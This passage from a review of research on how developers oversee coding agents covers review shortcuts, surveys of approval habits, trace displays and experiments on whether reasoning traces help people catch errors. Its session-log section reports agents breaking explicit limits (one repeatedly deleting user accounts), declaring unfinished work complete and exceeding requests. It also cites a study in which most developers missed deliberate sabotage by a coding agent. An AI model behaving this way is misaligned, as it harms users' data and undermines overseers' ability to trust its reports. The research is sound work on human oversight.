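The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. People who now leave agents running for hours may supervise them differently.

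### Four shortcuts

The participants used four shortcuts to save time when they reviewed an agent's work. The first was to assume that the agent had done what its plan said. One participant read the plan and looked at the result but ignored everything in between. This is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents skip many of their planned steps.

The second shortcut was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In the shipping example, all 12 tests pass but the invoices are wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run a healthcare platform. She tried new features on a private copy of the system and had to rely on tests and reviewing agents for what she couldn't see.

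Some of those checks failed silently. One audit stopped running but reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, leaving out the missing ones. She learned to test the tests by recreating a fault and checking that the right test failed. A developer who did this with the faulty `>` in `invoice.py` would see all 12 tests pass and realise that none of them covered invoices.

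One participant took a third shortcut, skimming the agent's reasoning and checking that each piece of work matched it. But agents nearly always do what they have just announced, so this check will usually pass even when the reasoning is wrong.

The fourth was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. A participant who didn't know a software library said they usually had to trust the model's use of it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents gives some protection against a random mistake by one of them, but less against a mistake both tend to make.

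### Care with code and care with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how the developers checked an agent's work:

| Practice | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Watch the agent's output and intervene when needed | 57% |
| Inspect diffs | 56% |
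| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Ask another AI tool to review the code | 12% |

Watching seems far more common in the survey, at 57%, than in the interviews. Newer agents and longer tasks may explain some of the difference, but the survey answer also covers anyone who glances at the screen and steps in now and then, so it doesn't measure how many developers read the reasoning.

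Developers who intervened most often did so because the agent had misread the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

Reading the code had limits too. Fifty-one percent of respondents found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

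Wu and colleagues also compared how carefully developers reviewed code with how carefully they approved actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so careful code reviewers may be no more careful than others when approving actions.

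Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and see more prompts, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful with four of the seven action types, including destructive commands.

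All of this is self-reported, and the sample isn't representative of developers in general. Quick approval can also be sensible for a familiar, low-risk command, but 21% of developers said they often approved requests to read secrets and other sensitive files without close review. That was the lowest rate for any type of action.

### Developers who do read the reasoning

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. Some watched the reasoning for obvious errors. One read for a while, left to do something else, then came back and stopped the agent if something seemed "really off". Another worked on other things or watched YouTube. The participants saw this waiting as a stage of the job separate from monitoring.

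Park and colleagues also studied Reddit discussions among developers. One developer read the reasoning both to steer the agent and to learn how to write a better prompt next time. The second use works even if the developer notices a mistake too late to stop it. For example, if the shipping agent wrote that invoices shared the same rule, the developer could add a note about `invoice.py` to the project's standing instructions for later runs.

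In the first 30 threads they analysed, the researchers marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work and 73 about monitoring. People may have more to write about reviewing, so these counts are weak evidence of how they spend their time.

Screen recordings give a more direct measure. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application. The study measured how long each developer watched the agent work, how many of 136 tests the code passed, and how well the developer could explain the first two tasks afterwards.

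| Result | Developers | Time spent watching the agent | Tests passed | Explanation score, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tests passed, good explanation | 4 | 24.7% | 104.5 | 10.8 |
| Many tests passed, poor explanation | 1 | 11.7% | 112 | 0 |
| Few tests passed, good explanation | 1 | 38.0% | 31 | 10 |
| Few tests passed, weaker explanation | 4 | 11.3% | 43.5 | 8.5 |

Time spent watching the agent was more closely associated with how well developers understood their work than with how well their code worked. The five developers who explained their work best spent 16 percentage points more of the session watching than the other five. The gap between those who passed more tests and those who passed fewer was 5.5 points, and it nearly disappeared when one participant was excluded.

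Only ten people took part, so this is only a pattern worth testing. Watching may have helped them understand, or people who wanted to understand may have chosen to watch. The recordings also can't show where anyone was looking, and "watching" included file edits and commands as well as text.

Even willing readers can find the trace unhelpful or lose focus. The 12 experienced users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that traces often described actions without evidence they could verify. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of the assistant's work.

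Many developers would rather have the agent stop at useful moments. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

In Wu and colleagues' larger survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. Neither pause would have helped with the shipping bug, because the agent didn't treat anything as ambiguous. A milestone check-in before the first edit might have helped, if the agent had said it would change only `shipping.py` because invoices used the same function.

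### What 20,574 sessions record

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the logs of 20,574 real sessions, including some from SWE-chat, for episodes of "misalignment". An episode counted if the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected or corrected it. A language model, GPT-5.4, found 16,118 such episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

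| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | Repeatedly changed cloud settings in ways that deleted user accounts |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when asked for pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature complete when the database lacked a column it needed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
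| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Insisted that files named in a build error didn't exist |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | Joined two commands with a symbol the shell didn't accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could take several forms. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment became less common per user message, but violated instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. A developer can often catch both without reading the reasoning.

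In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. These severity labels are the least reliable part of the analysis, because the model's labels matched the experts' for only 64% of a sample.

The figures on who fixed the problem cover only the 1,504 episodes (9.3%) that visibly ended in a fix. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. In the other episodes, the log doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem, partly because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

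The count leaves out errors that the agent fixed before anyone objected, as well as mistakes that the developer fixed by hand without comment or never noticed. Users therefore don't necessarily have to correct nine in ten of an agent's mistakes.

### How did the developer notice?

The logs give only partial clues about how developers noticed these problems. In five of the seven examples in the table, the developer reported an error message, a failed build or a failed test. In the scrolling example, the developer tried the page and asked how to reach the next one. In the slides example, the agent had stated the change in its reply. None of the quoted messages mentions the agent's reasoning.

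That fits the interviews, but Tang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the forms of misalignment, not how people noticed it. The method also favours problems with an obvious symptom. A developer who has just read a false sentence in the reasoning might type only "no, check the invoices too", and the log would not show that the reasoning prompted the objection.

Interruptions are slightly more informative, since someone who stops an agent halfway has probably seen something on the screen, although they may also have changed their mind. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that users interrupted agents in 5% of interactions and pushed back against the output in 41% of turns. Most objections therefore seem to come after the agent has finished a turn.

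To learn whether the trace helped, researchers would need to record what was on the screen just before each objection, and ideally where the developer was looking. Logging when developers expand the reasoning would be an easier first step.

### Watching live and reviewing afterwards

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is early enough to protect the software from most coding mistakes. Watching the agent live can still save time, and for some actions it's the only chance to prevent harm.

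| What goes wrong | Watching live | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooks `invoice.py` | Could save a round of corrections | Early enough if it happens before release |
| The agent works for an hour on a misread request | Could save most of the hour | Protects the shop, but the hour is gone |
| The agent deletes customer records | Works only if someone stops the command first | Too late, unless a backup works |
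| The agent sends a password to an outside service | Works only if someone stops the command first | Too late to prevent the leak, but the team can change the password |

Watching an agent live saves less time when the agent is hard to redirect. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The corrections in Wang and colleagues' study worked much better, but a developer who only senses that something is wrong can't give such precise corrections.

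The hardest damage to undo is often outside the code. Of the 11 severe episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, five affected outside systems and four affected the state of the project, for example by rewriting its version history. Command-line agents were also more likely than agents in a code editor to cause damage in these places. A diff may not show such damage, and reverting the code won't undo it.

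In the case of the deleted user accounts, the developer objected after the data was gone, which could only limit the damage. The agent then prepared another change that would have deleted the accounts again. This time an error message showed the danger beforehand, and the developer's objection prevented further damage.

An approval prompt is meant to create that second kind of moment every time by stopping the agent before it acts. It works only if the developer reads the command, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that many often don't. Limits on access can protect data even if nobody reads the command. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study kept her patients' live data where the agents couldn't reach it, so a bad command couldn't delete it.

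## Do people who read a trace find more errors?

In most experiments so far, reading an AI system's reasoning hasn't clearly made people better at rejecting its wrong answers, though they tend to trust the system more and agree with it more often. Most of this evidence comes from logic problems, exam questions and web searches. It may not apply fully to code, because developers can also run tests and read a diff.

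Someone judging an agent's work can accept work that is wrong (overreliance) or reject work that is right. Experiments need to count these two errors separately. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a reader who accepts everything will judge 80% of its work correctly but catch none of its mistakes.

### What people missed in a standard trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace resembles a coding agent's and includes a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

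In the opening study, each participant ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, so the errors below are ones that got past a person:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

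The one failed pizza order shows how a trace can mislead a careful reader. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log on the screen listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Because the log was wrong, the participant could have found the error only by looking at the cart, not by reading the log more closely.

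In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

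Some people noticed a problem but didn't meet the last condition for catching an error, which is to act on what they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three shorter displays

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore made three shorter displays by hand and tested them on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available alongside each display.

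Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

People judged wrong answers least accurately with the flowchart, which focused most on the agent's process, and most accurately with the specification, which focused on the result. But each display was used for different tasks, and only two of the three answers shown with each display were wrong. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so one unusually hard task could explain much of the difference.

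On average, participants liked the full trace least, but they ranked it best for checking an answer because it had the most detail.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the final test, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

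The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

g = J × (average with the new display − average with the standard trace) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation pooled across the two conditions, and J is the correction factor, which is slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 270.8 seconds with the standard trace and 229.6 with the new display. The difference is −41.2 seconds, s is about 61.7 and J is about 0.97, so g is −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new display.

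| Measure | Standard trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few people, the intervals are wide. Three of the four include zero, so even the gain in speed could be due to chance. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

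The small gain in accuracy didn't come from catching more errors, at least in this sample. People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, compared with 35 with the standard trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, since people wrongly rejected two of those with the standard trace and none with the new display.

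The increase in confidence could do harm, because a developer who feels sure about a patch will probably merge it without the extra test they might have run if they were unsure. Part of the increase may have come from the green ticks beside completed requirements. The researchers based these ticks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reader still saw a tick.

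All three studies gave every participant some form of trace, so they can show which displays people handle better but not whether a trace is better than none.

### A trace compared with the answer alone

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested this question with 559 people in *Explaining Too Much?*. Each person worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with an AI assistant. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI got exactly five right, and didn't tell participants which ones. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

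| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw the full trace solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer (a medium-sized effect of 0.54 standard deviations), but they thought they had done just as well. The summary made no measurable difference to the score but raised trust about as much as the full trace did.

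Everyone overestimated their score, and neither summaries nor full traces helped people tell which of their own answers were wrong. On a 100-point scale, people who saw only the AI's answer were 6.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The gap was 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with full traces, and the differences between these three gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

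The drop in scores has more than one possible explanation. GPT-5 supplies only summaries of its reasoning, so the full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models scored five out of ten, but they may have written differently or made more or less persuasive mistakes. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. Comparing the summary group with the answer-only group is fairer, because both used GPT-5. It is also closer to what users of commercial coding agents see. In that comparison, people who saw the summary showed more trust but performed no better.

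In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) separately counted how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, which the scores don't show. They gave science and maths problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam to high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong. Each group had 25 people.

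| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, raw reasoning led people to accept more of the right answers, which is a benefit, but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. It therefore didn't help them catch mistakes. This is a milder result than the one in the abstract, according to which reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

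People who were shown arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate about seven percentage points lower than people who were shown nothing. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Which reasoning people find readable

Raw reasoning may be unhelpful to readers partly because it is hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati asked 100 people to rate reasoning for questions about a short passage of facts. Four groups of 25 each saw one type of text: raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or correct step-by-step solutions that a program had built from the relevant facts.

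People rated whether they could follow each step without confusion, giving the raw traces 3.46 out of 5, the summaries 4.54 and the program's solutions 4.84. They also rated the raw traces 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.87 for the summaries. But when the researchers trained four small models on each type of text, three of them performed best with the raw traces, so text that helps a model reach an answer can still be hard for people to read.

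These are only ratings, since nobody in the study had to find an error. Ratings of effort also vary between experiments. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people who saw full traces reported about the same workload as those who saw only answers. Many of them probably didn't read closely. About 35% described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, and one participant complained that its responses were "so incredibly long".

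The summaries that readers preferred in Bhambri and colleagues' study are the same kind of text that raised trust but not scores in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment.

### How a trace can make a wrong answer look right

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test of the three shorter displays, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a sensible process can contain a badly executed step. A good programmer might have taken the same steps as the shipping agent, so someone who asks only "would I have done it this way?" will approve the half-finished fix.

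People do catch some mistakes by checking the process. One participant rejected an answer because the flowchart had no step for checking that a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Readers can spot a missing step by comparing the process with the request, but a step that is present may reassure them even if it went wrong.

Another explanation is that readers mistake the ease of following a fluent account of a problem for understanding the problem itself. Fernandes and colleagues looked for this in their data. People who saw a trace found the AI more interesting and exciting to use, and people who felt that way overestimated their scores more. Trust didn't predict overestimation once the researchers had accounted for this enjoyment. However, they measured trust and enjoyment after the problems, so people may have enjoyed the experience more because they thought they had done well.

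Palod and colleagues asked readers whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of the answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Finding the reasoning helpful was therefore a poor reason to accept an answer. Confusion may have been more useful, since most of the answers were wrong when people found the reasoning unhelpful.

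People also misjudge which parts of a model's reasoning affected later parts. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from models' reasoning about simple maths problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

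In one example, a model was working out how far a runner sprints in a week and wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced this one was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, although a reader would naturally guess it was the one stating the 60 metres. A reader can still find a false claim without knowing what role it played, but will find it harder to tell which of an agent's many false claims damaged the patch.

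A detailed trace can also make a single bad step harder to find. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final test, participants often checked the parts with clear-cut answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

Missing information is especially hard to notice, so a shorter trace won't necessarily help. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the pieces of reasoning, and they asked each person directly whether theirs contained one.

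| What the researchers did to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Left it correct | 15.5% |
| Removed an important step | 39.4% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |

Once the summary left out the shipping agent's false statement about `invoice.py`, the error would move from an easier row of this table to a harder one. The percentages come from moral judgements, so they won't transfer to code, but an omission would be harder to notice in either setting because the reader has no wrong statement to check.

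People also responded to tone, reporting an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5% when it used words such as "clearly" and "definitely". The confident wording didn't change their stated trust, but it seems to have made them less likely to look for a problem.

A trace can even lead people to neglect what they already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted hiring decisions with advice from an AI. For the first 20 candidates, everyone worked from the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

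The extra score improved people's accuracy less when they could read the AI's reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with a brief version and 15.0 with a long one. During those 20 decisions, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without its reasoning and more than 81% of the time with either version. A confident explanation from a coding agent could similarly persuade a developer to ignore a vague memory that invoices have their own shipping code.

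Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before they see the AI's. In the shipping example, a developer who first listed the files that should change might have included `invoice.py`. This may not be enough, because Chen, Gao and Liang had everyone make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI's reasoning still increased agreement with that advice.

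### Do these results apply to code?

Developers have better ways to check an answer than most of these participants had. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't verify the answers, so that they would have to depend on the explanation. Developers can look at the code, so a trace can be useful to them as a list of things to check, even if it is a poor basis for judging the patch.

People seem to find more errors when they can check each step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and a higher share in interactive versions. The study compared ways of presenting the reasoning, so it doesn't show how many errors people would have found by solving the problems themselves.

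But people can have a way to check an answer and still miss mistakes. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final test could use the whole web and knew that their job was to judge the answer, yet they missed nearly half of the wrong answers. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, a 2026 study of over 100 developers, 94% failed to detect deliberate sabotage by a coding agent. The researchers attributed this partly to minimal code review and too much trust.

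Limited evidence suggests that experts gain less from a trace, though their expertise could still help. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged the answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer, 79.2% with a summary, and 63.6% with raw reasoning. Among participants who couldn't solve the problem, raw reasoning raised accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9%. The expert groups were probably small, because the researchers had picked problems that most participants couldn't solve. If the pattern holds for code, an expert might do better to read the diff first and consult the trace about anything that looks odd.

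The direct evidence from programming is mixed. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes a tool that tests hypotheses about a bug as a programmer would, then explains its patch. The explanations could improve developers' assessments of the patches, and most of the students in the study missed them when they were absent. This is the most encouraging result for traces, but the tool predates today's coding agents, and its explanations followed a more orderly method than an agent's running commentary.

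In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), people rated error messages rewritten by a language model more favourably than Python's standard ones, but their success at debugging didn't show the same pattern. This resembles the results for logic problems, even though programmers can run the code to see whether a fix works. Other studies, including *AgentStepper* (2026) and *From Watching to Steering*, have tested whether developers can follow agents' runs and locate bugs with redesigned displays.

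The experiments suggest that the invented 70% chance of recognising a visible sign was too high. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final test, people caught 54% of the wrong answers (13 of 24). Replacing 70% with 54% in the chain, and keeping the other invented numbers, lowers the chance of catching a mistake from 25% to about 19%. The 54% is only a stand-in, because it comes from web search tasks and many participants found errors by doing the task themselves.

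Real reviews may also be harder than the experiments. Participants knew they were there to judge the AI, saw one answer at a time, and got wrong answers about half the time. A developer whose agent is usually right has less reason to stay alert. Several people told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they wouldn't check so carefully in everyday life.

To test this directly for coding agents, researchers could ask two groups of developers to review the same patches, half of them wrong. One group would see the diff and the test results, and the other would also see the trace. The researchers would count accepted bad patches and rejected good ones separately, and record how long each review took.

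Such a test would need far more data than the studies of 12 people provide. By a standard rule of thumb, a study needs about 400 judgements of bad patches in each group to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share caught. If each developer reviewed ten patches, five of them bad, each group would need about 80 developers, and somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

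## Which ways of showing an agent's work help people find errors?

In small tests, displays that organise an agent's recorded actions helped people work out what went wrong in a run. Explanations written by another model also helped, but they made readers more confident, which is only useful when the explanation is right. Showing people the choices an agent could have made differently led them to defer to it less, but took extra time and effort. None of these tests measured how often people accept a bad patch that looks finished.

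### What goes wrong when people judge only the output

The simplest way to supervise an agent is to look only at the finished product and report any faults. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, tested this with a coding agent that wrote scripts for Blender, a 3D graphics program. The agent had to place two or three trees and one or two cars around a house. One person looked at each finished picture and checked that every object was there, rested on the ground, had a plausible size and didn't overlap another. The agent then tried again using that person's comments.

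The agent failed in all 30 runs, ten at each of three levels of detail in the instructions. Its fixes tended to go in circles, as in these three consecutive runs:

1. The script treated the ground as an obstacle. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the script found nowhere to put them and ran out of time. The person saw that objects were missing.
2. The agent reworked the placement, but left the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars appeared, and some objects overlapped.
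3. After a comment about the overlap, the agent put everything back into the collision check, including the ground. The script ran out of time again.

The comments described real faults, but a missing tree can have many causes, and the picture couldn't show that the script had run out of time. A record of the run could have shown this, and Wang and Wang suggest displaying such events next to the picture.

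In three further tests, the agent's instructions included leaving the ground out of the collision check, and it succeeded within three cycles of feedback each time. The other groups stopped after two cycles, so the comparison isn't quite even. The extra instruction also gave the agent the diagnosis, so the result shows only that it could write the code once someone had found the cause. It doesn't show that a better display would have helped anyone find it.

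Judging only the output works better when a fault points to a single cause. If a customer complains about a €4.95 shipping charge on an invoice, the developer will probably look first at the code that produces invoices.

### A map of what the agent did

VibeTrace, the display described in *From Watching to Steering*, is based on interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, eight of them software engineers. Most reviewed a run after it had finished, though some watched the steps when a task was risky or ambiguous. They could see that a command had failed but often couldn't tell why. If the agent went wrong, they could let it continue and risk more errors, or start again and lose the good work.

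VibeTrace draws a run of the coding agent OpenCode as a branching map. Each point is a recorded action, such as reading a file or running a command. Failed actions are red, and actions that took longer have larger points. A user can hover over a point to see its inputs and outputs, or click it to jump to the full record.

To test the map, the researchers took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Twenty people each answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's ordinary terminal output.

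| | OpenCode's terminal output | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |

With the map, people gave five wrong answers out of 100, compared with 24 with the ordinary display, and took less than half as long. Both differences were statistically significant. This is the clearest evidence that rearranging the record of a coding agent's run can make it easier to understand.

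It is weaker evidence that developers would catch more bugs. Readers who are asked where an error occurred know that there is one, and the multiple-choice options narrow their search. A developer reviewing a finished patch gets neither kind of help. The chance of a catch was about 19%, calculated with the recognition rate from the web-search experiment. If the map improved recognition of mistakes in real reviews by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, that chance would rise to about 24%.

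The red points also mark only actions that returned an error. In one example, a user saw three of them in a run meant to produce a web page. One was a search that hit a usage limit, which did no lasting harm. The other two came from the agent's attempts to save its work without permission to write files. The user still relied on the agent's own summary at the end of the run to learn this.

VibeTrace also lets users go back to an earlier action and continue from there with new instructions. One user was building a website that suggested meals, and the agent chose a visual style without asking. The user went back to just before the coding began and told the agent to settle the design first. This kept the earlier discussion of features, and the old version stayed on the map for comparison.

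Only a separate study of eight people tested this feature, and that study didn't compare restarting from an earlier step with sending a correction. Participants gave VibeTrace an average usability score of 85.9 out of 100. Judging by their cursor movements, six spent most of their time in the map and two in the chat.

Other researchers have built similar displays but tested them less. *Agent ATO* (2026) turns the console logs of a coding agent called Pi into a timeline, and supports the design with example cases. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) draws a graph of an agent's actions, coloured by phase of work, and reports a preliminary comparison with five participants.

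### Stepping through a run and checking each change

*AgentStepper* adapts the debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect it one step at a time. It is intended for people who build agents and are looking for bugs in the harness rather than in the code the agent writes.

AgentStepper shows the harness's exchanges with the model in one column and its exchanges with the tools in another. A user can pause before or after any event, edit a prompt, command or result, and let the run continue. AgentStepper also saves the files after every tool call, so the user can see a diff for each step. To shorten the record, another language model summarises each event in one sentence, so the display mixes recorded events with generated text.

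In a test of AgentStepper with twelve computer science students and PhD candidates, half used the tool and half read the ordinary logs in a code editor. They first answered 14 questions about a run in which an agent got stuck repeating the same edit. They then examined two failed runs, with 12 minutes for each to find the bug in the agent's own program. The bug results exclude one AgentStepper user because they already knew the agents involved.

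| | Ordinary logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Found the bug in RepairAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the bug in ExecutionAgent | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The paper reports statistically significant differences on both bug tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with such small groups. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as one in six against three in five about a quarter of the time. Combining the two tasks gives two of twelve against six of ten, which is stronger evidence but still borderline.

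A diff can reveal errors that an action log hides. In the RepairAgent bug, the agent's edits never reached the code, although the tool returned a success message each time. Someone reading the log would see each edit reported as successful, but the diffs would show that the files hadn't changed. The person whose shopping cart was missing an item had the same problem, because the log listed the item as added. An action log reliably records what a tool returned, but the tool can be wrong, so the state of the files is better evidence.

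The researchers think the one-sentence summaries also helped, but their test can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the step-by-step diffs, because the people with ordinary logs had neither. The participants worked from finished runs, so the results can't show whether pausing or editing a live run is useful.

### An explanation written by another model

A display can also tell the reader what went wrong. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) gave small programming problems to a GPT-4 agent and collected 32 failed runs. Another system that used GPT-4 models sorted each failure into one of five categories and wrote a report with a diagram of the run, an explanation of the cause and recommended fixes.

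Ten software developers and ten people in other jobs, such as product management and design, each looked at three failures. They saw one as a raw trace, one as a raw trace with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as a structured report.

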